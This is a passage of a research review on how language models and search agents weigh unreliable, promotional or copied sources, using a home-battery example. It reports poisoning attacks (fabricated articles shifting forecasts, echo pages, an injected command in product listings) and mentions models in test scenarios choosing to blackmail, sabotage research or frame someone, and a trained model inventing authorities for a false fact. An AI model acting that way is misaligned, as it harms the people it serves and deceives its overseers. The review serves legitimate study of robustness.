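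The summary scores depend heavily on Reddit. Gemini used the unreliable document in about 63% of summaries when it came from Reddit, but in 10% when it came from one of the three worse sources. Models generally gave Reddit the most weight of the unreliable sources, sometimes by a wide margin, and gave 4chan and the anonymous documents the least. This matches the researchers' ranking fairly well, except that fan fiction misled the models slightly more often than 4chan did.

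All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately, but they did not consistently act on that judgment. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source" and said to use it with caution, but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Similarly, an assistant could note that the 40% figure comes from a seller and still use it several paragraphs later to calculate how quickly the battery pays for itself.

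The order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 was more accurate when the reliable document came first, and GPT-4o was often more accurate when that document came last. An assistant's answer about the battery could therefore change if the search engine swapped two results.

A second version of the contradiction task used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and the other from a site with a record of unreliable stories. The researchers inserted a trivial conflicting detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 20% to 29%, and Gemini's from 9% to 24%. Most of Gemini's failures were replies of "I don't know", which it gave 22% of the time. When the researchers asked it to explain, it typically said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still declined to use it.

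The failure rates are probably higher partly because both articles read like ordinary news, whereas a 4chan rant looks nothing like an encyclopaedia entry. A seller who follows AutoGEO's advice on neutral tone also writes a page that looks much like an independent one. The news results are therefore probably a better guide to sales pages than the 4chan results, although neither version of the task included a seller.

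### Wording, prestige and popularity

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, left out web addresses, which are one clue to a page's quality, to see which features of the text itself influence a model. They collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They then gave a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

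The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should make little difference to style or relevance. Compared with that, more confident wording, scientific references and extra information had a neutral to negative effect on the win rate. Making the text more relevant to the question helped much more, even when the only change was a sentence at the top stating which question the text was about.

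The models were GPT-4, an early Claude and three open models from the Llama 2 era, so these results describe older systems. Confident wording didn't affect their judgments, which was useful because a copywriter can add it to anything. But references didn't affect them either, and that was a fault, because references give a reader something to check. The battery maker could also have exploited the models' preference for relevance by putting "Does a home battery save money?" at the top of its page, which would probably have raised the page's search ranking too.

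Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. A model's own account of what influences it may therefore be wrong, so developers should test this by changing the page and seeing whether the answer changes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, used this approach with newer models and more commercial phrases. They asked the models to choose the best option from a short list of papers, products or job applicants. In the shopping test, the best product met every requirement in the request, and the others each missed one. The researchers then added a promotional feature to one of the worse products. The table shows how often the models chose the best product before and after the change.

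| Added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| Thousands of recent sales | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Flash sale or low stock | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |

Claims of popularity lowered accuracy the most for every model. Marketing pressure ("Only 1 Left") had a large effect only on GPT-4o. Small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any change ranged from 72% to 93.5% across the three rows.

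In the paper-review test, the models had to pick a paper that reviewers had rated highly over papers the reviewers had narrowly rejected. Adding a famous affiliation, such as MIT or Google DeepMind, to a rejected paper cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57% and GPT-4o's from 94% to 84%. Rewriting a rejected paper to claim an "Unprecedented Paradigm Shift" lowered no model's accuracy by more than three points.

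This fits the older finding that a confident tone has little effect. "Installed in 10,000 homes" would probably help the battery maker more than "revolutionary", and the company could keep the phrase while following AutoGEO's advice to remove promotional language.

Models are sometimes right to respond to such claims. If 10,000 households really bought the battery last month, that is weak evidence that it works. Tang and colleagues count any shift as bias because they made the claims up, but the models had no way to detect that. The shopping result is harder to justify, because the product lacks a feature the customer asked for, and its popularity does not change that.

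The options were also deliberately close in quality. In a separate recruitment test, when the other applicants lacked two qualifications instead of one, GPT-4o chose the best applicant at least 98% of the time, whatever the researchers added. Promotional claims therefore matter most when the choice is close, as it often is between competing batteries.

A warning in the prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to guard against bias and put quality first, popularity claims lowered its shopping accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. The effect of a prestigious brand fell from 8.5 points to 4.5. The SMeL Test's prompts also warned about poor sources, and the models still failed often, so a developer should not rely on warnings alone.

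Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models with 14 billion parameters on 50 recruitment examples that explained why the best applicant was better and why the model should ignore the added claim. For a DeepSeek model, the drop in accuracy caused by a fake endorsement shrank from 12.7 points to 5.3. For a Qwen model, it shrank only from 3.3 points to 2. Qwen's accuracy with the endorsement present rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because training made it better at choosing applicants in general. The tests used the same kind of task as the training, so the gains may not carry over to batteries.

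### Confidence when the evidence is weak

An assistant could repeat the maker's claim and still express suitable doubt about it. To test this, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured models' confidence as well as their accuracy in *From Evidence to Belief*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and mathematics, with different kinds of evidence. One kind gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

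| Evidence supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Sound explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Unrelated passage | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False statements | 87.5% | 67.5% |

The guesses raised accuracy by 15 points, almost as much as the sound explanations did. GPT-4o had evidently taken answers from passages that gave no good reason to believe them. This helped because the guesses happened to be right, but it could just as easily do harm when a passage contains a seller's untested figure.

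Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported less confidence when given a guess than when given a sound explanation, as it should. But across both models and all the question sets, they found no significant change in stated confidence when they supplied a guess instead of no evidence. Guesses slightly raised confidence when they estimated it from the probabilities the model gave to its words, or from how often it repeated an answer.

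False evidence did the most harm where a model had little ability of its own. On the mathematics questions, it cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% while raising its stated confidence from 74% to 93%. GPT-4o also became less accurate on these questions, but its confidence fell slightly. A question about a battery released last month is closer to these mathematics questions than to familiar school science, because the model has no knowledge to check the page against.

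Kim and colleagues also attributed correct answers either to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post. The models usually stated more confidence when the source was reputable, but they were no more accurate, and on some measures they were slightly less accurate. Because both versions contained the correct answer, the test doesn't show whether a model would reject a false claim from a poor source.

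### Whether explicit reasoning helps

When Wu and colleagues stated the speakers' motives, reasoning models matched the rational model less closely than all four of the larger models that answered without extended reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had correlations of about 0.7 with the rational model and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.33, even though the long chain of working that reasoning models write before they answer should give them more opportunity to consider who wrote a page. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the buyer but −0.14 when it advised a user, which is the role of the homeowner's assistant.

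These results are less reliable than the others. Wu and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens (word fragments) of output, which could have cut their reasoning short, and ran them 10 times per setting instead of the usual 40. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not help much either. It made no significant difference when the motives were stated, and on the real adverts with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation averaged 0.14 when it reasoned first and 0.27 when it answered directly.

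Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three of their tasks. Their figures clearly support this for contradictions, where the reasoning models in the table failed 3.5% to 9.3% of the time and the other two models failed about 20% of the time. On the other two tasks, most of the advantage comes from Gemini. When an unreliable document was the only source, o3 repeated it as often as GPT-4o did, and it included unreliable material in more of its summaries (54% against 41%).

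The tasks in the two studies also differ. A model only has to write down that one source is better, and then use it, to resolve a contradiction. To match the rational model, it has to adjust a rating by the right amount for each combination of speaker and payment, and a general note to be cautious doesn't specify the size of the adjustment. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, although nobody has tested it directly.

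Tang and colleagues compared a standard Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to a reasoning model of the same size. A blatant command to choose a particular product cut the reasoning model's shopping accuracy from 91% to 45%, compared with a fall from 89.5% to 8.5% for the standard model. But claims of popularity reduced both models' accuracy to 66.5%, and marketing pressure hurt only the reasoning model. Reasoning seems to help more against obvious manipulation than against claims that sound like ordinary evidence.

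If a reasoning model has both a maker's page claiming savings of 40% and an independent test showing 10%, it will probably rely on the test. If it has only the maker's page, more reasoning may not stop it from repeating the 40% figure.

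## Fine-tuning models on labelled source quality

The models in the SMeL Test could usually identify the better source, but they often used the worse one anyway. Developers can target this gap by fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples in which the right answer depends on the quality of the source. The hard part is making sure the model learns to weigh sources, rather than learning a simpler habit that fits the same examples.

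### Credibility-aware Generation

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tried this with a method they called Credibility-aware Generation. They had found that models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of credibility labels in a prompt. They therefore built training examples from existing question-answering datasets, in four steps:

1. They divided the retrieved text into pieces, some of them whole documents and others single sentences.
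2. A search tool scored how well each piece matched the question. The researchers turned the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility and attached one to each piece.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled pieces and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account. Because GPT-3.5 already had the answer, it did not need to be good at judging credibility.
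4. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to write those explanations when given only the question and the labelled pieces.

The fine-tuning minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, all pairs (c, d), y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question, d is a piece of text, c is its label and yᵢ is the i-th word fragment of the explanation. The formula has no term that rewards good use of credibility. A model learns to use the labels only if they help it predict the explanation.

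Pan and colleagues report a training set of about 15,000 examples. Their appendix lists 27,440, but 12,552 of those come from one medical dataset, and the rest total 14,888.

The training labels measured relevance and had nothing to do with who wrote the text. A battery maker's page that closely matched the homeowner's question would have received a "high". Source reliability entered only in the tests, where the full formula was

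credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

R is relevance and S is source reliability, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the page's age, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If the maker's page is new and highly relevant but S is 1, its credibility is 1. With a six-month threshold, a seven-month-old independent report that scores 3 on both R and S has a credibility of 2. Taking the minimum prevents high relevance from making up for low reliability, which can happen in systems that multiply or add the scores.

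One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. Language models wrote fake articles supporting wrong options, and in the hardest version three-quarters of the articles were fake. Each article carried a reliability rating, which was low for fake articles and high for real ones. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this and two other tests.

| Training and input | Multi-document questions | Outdated news | Fake news |
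|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no labels | 28.0% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| No fine-tuning, labels in the prompt | 37.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, labels in the prompt | 37.2% | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Credibility-aware fine-tuning | 50.9% | 82.6% | 44.2% |

For the third row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar data without labels or explanations. On fake news, the credibility-aware model beat the untrained model with labels by 23 points, but this ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 17 of them. Credibility-aware training added only about 6 points, compared with 14 and 24 on the other two tests. Because that training combined labels with explanations, the results don't show which of the two helped.

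Even with accurate reliability ratings, the fine-tuned Llama model got more than half the fake-news questions wrong. A Mistral version answered 61.3% correctly. ChatGPT scored 45.0% without fine-tuning when prompted to analyse each document's credibility, about the same as the Llama model.

Better labels helped a lot on ordinary questions. When Pan and colleagues gave a high label only to the text that supported the correct answer, the smaller Llama model's average accuracy rose by 14.4 points across three datasets. These labels partly give the answer away, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer can expect.

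The researchers also tried deleting the low-credibility documents instead of labelling them. Seven comparison models worked from the remaining documents, and none beat the credibility-aware Llama model on any of the seven datasets. This supports discounting a seller's page rather than deleting it, although the comparison varies the model as well as the treatment of the documents.

Later systems, including those of Adila and colleagues and of Li and Chen, have had some success with credibility scores without this training, perhaps because newer models are better at using labels. Fine-tuning can also target narrower faults. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses it to stop repetition from swaying a model while preserving the model's preferences among sources.

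### Vigilance without blanket distrust

A model could do well on the fake-news test by rejecting everything with a low label, but it would then reject the battery maker's price list too. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) measures vigilance in a way that penalises blanket rejection. In the experiment, one model plays Sokoban, a puzzle game of pushing boxes onto goals, while a second model advises it. The advisor is given the solution and told either to help the player or to make it fail.

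The player scores +1 for a game in which it ignores bad advice or follows good advice, and −1 for a game in which it does the opposite. The measure leaves out games where the player would have done what the advisor wanted anyway, since those reveal nothing about the advice. The result is

vigilance = (good decisions − bad decisions) / games counted

A player with 14 good decisions and 6 bad ones scores 0.4. If half of the counted games have a malicious advisor, a player that always follows advice scores 0, and so does one that always ignores it.

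Robinson and colleagues ran five models on ten puzzles. Their only intervention was to warn the player that the advisor might be trying to mislead it.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |

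The warning helped Gemini the most and barely helped DeepSeek-R1 or Claude. GPT-5's scores reflect only its resistance to bad advice, because it solves every puzzle without help and good advice cannot raise its scores.

Grok's result is the most worrying for a developer because it could solve nearly every puzzle alone, but bad advice often led it to fail. When models given bad advice failed puzzles they could otherwise solve, they generally wrote less reasoning than when they played alone, as if the advice had replaced their own planning. A more capable model may therefore not check a seller's claims.

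Robinson and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a next step but did not try it. Their task is also easier than the homeowner's in one respect, because the player can check advice against the board, while an assistant cannot check the claimed 40% saving from the maker's page. Their scoring rule would still suit battery pages, since an assistant could gain a point for accepting the maker's price and lose one for accepting its untested savings figure.

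### Learning about sources from training data alone

A model might also learn which sources to trust without reliability labels, because statements from reliable sources fit the rest of its training data better. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people.

In the first stage, researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and, separately, on questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions with the same tags but no questions about the new names.

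When the researchers then asked the model about the new names, it relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The differences were small but statistically significant. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition was right. The tag made no difference when it was right half the time, but when it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. If a developer trained a model on examples in which sellers were almost always wrong, the model might likewise give the label "seller" more weight than good evidence on the page.

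The effect was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it vanished when the famous person's name did not come last in the definition. On one test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

More importantly for retrieval, the effect did not appear when the definitions were in the prompt. Implicit meta-learning changes what a model learns during training, so it could affect what an assistant remembers about batteries, but it would not change how the assistant interprets a page it has just fetched.

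Results were less encouraging with more realistic training documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on generated articles, textbooks and other documents that supported false claims. How credible the documents appeared had no strong effect on what the models came to believe. The tags in the first experiment could predict the truth perfectly, but no style of document is that reliable.

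Developers can also attach source information during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address above its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses ordinary text so the finished model also works without addresses.

Labelling training text with its source can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, averaged over nine tasks. Adding scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labelling training text can hurt performance when the prompt is short, because the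 model becomes worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words.

These pretraining results concern general performance, not trust in sources. However, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text associate eight news outlets with credibility levels that correlate with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, though with some errors. A small battery maker probably appears too rarely in training data for a model to learn its reputation, so the model would have to recognise from the page that the company is a seller.

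### A matched pair of training examples

A developer could teach a model to discount promotional certainty using pairs of examples that differ only in publisher. For example, a battery maker and an independent laboratory might each publish the same sentence.

| Part of the example | Maker's page | Laboratory's page |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this battery lower my bills? | Will this battery lower my bills? |
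| Sentence on the page | "Over one year, the battery cut household bills by 40%." | "Over one year, the battery cut household bills by 40%." |
| Publisher | The company that sells the battery | A laboratory that earns nothing from sales |
| Label | Interested source; no trial data shown | Independent source; no trial data shown |
| Target answer | "The maker says the battery cut bills by 40% over a year. I found no independent test, so I wouldn't count on saving that much." | "An independent laboratory reports that the battery cut bills by 40% over a year. Your saving will depend on your tariff and whether you have solar panels." |

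The answers should differ this much because the evidence does. In the earlier odds calculation, the maker's claim barely changed the homeowner's belief, while an independent tester's report more than doubled it.

A model trained only on the maker's version could produce every target answer by doubting all savings claims, or all pages about batteries, and one trained only on the laboratory's version could do so by repeating whatever it read. Neither shortcut works when the training set contains both versions, because the question and the sentence are identical and the model can predict the answer only from the source.

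Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, took a similar precaution for a different purpose. They wanted a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true, so that safety researchers could test how it behaves in invented situations. They trained it mainly on documents built around false facts, but included some true facts so that it would not learn to associate the mark with falsehood. They also included ordinary requests in which the marked part was empty or held an irrelevant fact, which taught the model to leave its other answers unchanged.

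With only one kind of pair, the model could still learn a shortcut, such as trusting any page that uses the word "laboratory". The developer therefore also needs pages from the maker's own laboratory, with target answers that attribute the result to the maker. Other pairs should keep the publisher the same and change the claim. In these, the assistant should state the maker's price plainly but call the $90 billion figure a forecast, even when a laboratory publishes it. Some makers' pages should link to a sound independent trial, so that the model learns to rely on the evidence rather than the source's label.

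A model that always gets labels in training may never learn to look for the publisher. A developer could remove the labels in the last part of training, as the pretraining work did with web addresses. This may well help, but that work did not test it on source quality.

### Transfer to new products and page styles

A model trained on thousands of battery pairs may not generalise to other topics. Credibility-aware Generation gives some evidence that training on labels can generalise, because models trained on relevance labels could also use labels that reflected a page's age or source. But the labels were explicit in both cases, so the result does not show that a model can recognise an unfamiliar seller without one.

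Variety in the training data probably helps. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often their model acted on a new false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. By analogy, a developer with a fixed budget should probably cover many products with a few pages each.

However, those new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on facts from two public datasets. The trained model also changed its position more easily when challenged than models trained at length on a single fact.

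The experiment also suggests that teaching models to trust a label can be dangerous. In one answer, the model invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. If an assistant learned to trust a "high credibility" label as completely, a seller who obtained that label for their page could do more damage than before the training.

Research on alignment, or training models to behave as their developers intend, offers broader evidence about transfer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations that tempted a model to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the values behind the decision, the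 rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well and led to better behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

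Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey studied source quality, and judging a battery maker's claim is a different problem from refusing to blackmail someone. Still, their findings suggest writing target answers that give the reason for the doubt. A model trained to say of a battery that "the company profits if you buy, and it shows no trial" could apply the same reasoning to a mattress, which "be careful with battery savings" would not help it do.

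To test whether the training transfers, a developer should keep some products, page styles and types of seller out of the training data. If the training pages are all brochures for batteries and heat pumps, the test could use mattress reviews by sites that earn a commission, or neutral pages written to AutoGEO's rules. The test pages should come in matched pairs too, so that the developer can compare the model's confidence in the two versions.

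Suppose the trained model gives the battery saving a probability of 0.77 after the laboratory's page and 0.32 after the maker's. For a comparable mattress claim, probabilities of 0.75 after a tester's page and 0.35 after a seller's would show good transfer. If both were about 0.70, the model would be giving sellers' pages as much weight as testers'. If both were about 0.30, it would be discounting all sources, which would look like success on a test that contained only sellers' pages.

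The developer also has to avoid adding the test pages to the training set when the results are disappointing. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to their test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who did the same with mattress pages would get a better score but could no longer tell whether the model had learned to weigh sources. Nobody appears to have published a transfer test of this kind for sellers' pages.

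## Training search agents when one claim is copied across many pages

Matched training pairs teach a model to weigh one page at a time, but a search usually returns several. Suppose the battery maker issues a press release saying its battery "cuts bills by 40%". A reseller pastes it into a product page, two blogs paraphrase it, and a "ten best home batteries" article lists the figure without naming a source. The homeowner's assistant now finds five pages that agree, but four are echoes, meaning copies or paraphrases that add no independent evidence.

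### How copies inflate a claim

Suppose a trade magazine tries the battery in a few homes and reports the 40% saving, and its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The homeowner starts with a probability of 0.30, or odds of 0.43. The report raises the odds to 1.71 and the probability to 0.63. Two blogs then repeat the magazine's figure. An assistant that treats the three pages as three separate tests multiplies the original odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and ends with a probability of 0.96.

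That would be correct if three laboratories had each tested the battery. With one test and two copies, the answer should stay at 0.63, because the blogs would have repeated the magazine whether or not it was right. In general, the assistant should multiply by

ratio for a later page = P(page | claim true, earlier pages) / P(page | claim false, earlier pages)

A pure copier is equally likely to repeat a figure whether it is true or false, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1. A blogger who checks a little before posting might repeat the figure with probability 0.50 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false, a ratio of 1.25. Two such bloggers would raise the probability that the figure is true from 0.63 to 0.73.

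Counting copies as separate evidence can also undo a correct discount. The maker's own claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12 and should leave the homeowner's probability at 0.32, but an assistant that counts the claim ten times reaches 0.57.

Copying is common even in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample left out many matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and only 8 were press releases. Resellers and review sites may copy more than newspapers do, but the study did not cover them.

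*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that led back to one original source.

### Whether models notice the copies

Metales and colleagues also tested how models judge copied claims. They wrote reports that made false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented outlets, so a model could judge the claims only from the reports. The table shows how often four models accepted the false claims. In the last column, the model also received a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

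| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation even when a note labelled them as copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so copies could hardly make it worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note but overcorrected. Three copies of one story are as much evidence as one report, but the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three labelled copies. It also rejected true claims when the note was present.

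Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently, compared with 76% when the reports were identical. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions. It also warns that several agents may add little independent information if they share a model family or a set of documents. If three subagents all read the maker's press release, the lead agent has only one source.

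A model can recognise that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a migraine drug trial, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report of a separate trial. When asked which added an independent study, the model chose the separate trial in all ten attempts. When asked in other conversations to combine the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation in all five. Two other drug topics gave the same result. On two further topics, an instruction to group reports by study cut this error from four in five attempts to none, though smaller models responded less consistently.

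A system could instead remove the copies before the model reads them. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues showed each model one report per group of detected copies. This lowered the models' acceptance rate by 10 to 24 points for copied lies and by at most 4.2 points for truths.

The method depends on finding the copies. The team's text-matching tool caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Even 92% is too low for a simple rule such as "believe a claim once two independent sources report it". With ten copies, the chance that at least one slips through and looks like a second source is

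1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

and in the simulation, that rule accepted 57% of the copied lies.

To detect reworded copies, the team compared names, dates and figures instead of phrasing. The tool treats a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised just 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It would probably also miss a blog post that adds a paragraph about local electricity prices to the maker's press release.

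### Repetition against source quality

*Whose Facts Win?* tested whether models that prefer better sources also resist repetition from poor ones. Each of 13 open models saw two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

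The models broadly preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government source. When two social media users gave one answer in separate tables and a government source gave another, all 13 models favoured the users' answer. The same happened when a single user's table appeared twice, although this added no new source. But when the researchers listed both users above one table, so that the text appeared only once, the models still favoured the government's answer. The average shift was 34 points with two users in separate tables, 30 with one user repeated and only 6 with two users sharing a table. The models responded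 mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many users gave the answer.

Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to imitate its own judgment from before the repetition. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees each conflict once. The student sees it both with and without a repeated table, and training minimises

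loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

where D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The smaller term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the larger one teaches it to answer as if the repetition were absent.

Combined with a prompt about credibility, the method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The gains carried over to source types left out of training. However, the student learns from the original model, so if that model gives a seller's claims too much weight, the student will too. The method also includes no cases in which two laboratories independently agree, so a developer would have to add some to keep the model from ignoring real confirmation. The test was narrow, using tables instead of prose and forcing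 a choice between two answers.

### More news, worse forecasts

Added pages can distort a system's forecasts as well as its factual answers. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built three forecasting systems from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The systems searched 17.4 million news articles, summarised the relevant ones and gave probabilities for 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. The researchers then added fabricated articles to the collection, written to push a forecast in a chosen direction.

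One fabricated article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and five articles moved between 69% and 73% of them. Five articles also raised the average squared error of the system that had been most accurate from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% to every question (0.25). One system's forecast that the football club Nice would win the French league rose from 25% to 85%.

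Some of these forecasts would have crossed the line with any new articles. Five balanced articles on the same topic moved between 17% and 32% of forecasts across it, and simply rerunning one system moved 12%. Subtracting the effect of the balanced articles from the 69% to 73% leaves 46 to 50 percentage points due to the five slanted ones.

Articles shifted the forecasts by about 21 points whether they were labelled as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or frequently seen outlets. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* did prefer some sources over others, but they saw the source directly above each table, while Lu and Zhang's systems summarised the articles before forecasting. The summaries may have left out the publisher's name, which could explain the different results.

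Genuine news also made the systems overconfident. Without articles, one system gave the events an average probability of 20%. With three to five real articles, that average rose to 46%, though only 15% of the events happened. An assistant that reads five enthusiastic pages about the home-battery market could similarly become more confident in the $90 billion forecast, even if none of the pages were planted. Larger models may be more skeptical, but Lu and Zhang did not test any.

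### Why search agents stop too soon

The models in these experiments mostly judged material they were given. A search agent can look for better evidence, but it may not do so. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents by adding one plausible page that stated a wrong answer directly. The correct records were still available, but the agents did not consistently consult and reconcile them.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, studied the effect of up to eight such pages, then trained agents to handle them. Their 1,114 test questions each require at least two steps. One asks when the man who employed the architect William Flannery entered the publishing business. An agent must first learn that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst and then find the passage stating that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. The researchers call the passage that states the answer the "primary evidence."

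The agents searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times. Yang and colleagues then added passages that repeated a false claim, such as that Hearst entered publishing in 1890, but left the primary evidence in place.

Across five untrained models and seven agents trained with reinforcement learning, eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that had been correct without them. In the agents the team studied most closely, a single echo overturned 29% to 48%. Echoes overturned correct answers about as often in a model with 32 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion.

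The agents adopted false answers mostly because they failed to find the primary evidence. On questions they could otherwise answer, three agents retrieved that evidence 53% to 72% of the time when one page echoed the false claim, but only 20% to 31% of the time when eight pages did. With eight echoes, they adopted the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases when they found the evidence and in 70% to 85% when they missed it. The echoes filled the top results, and the agents took the first stated answer and stopped searching.

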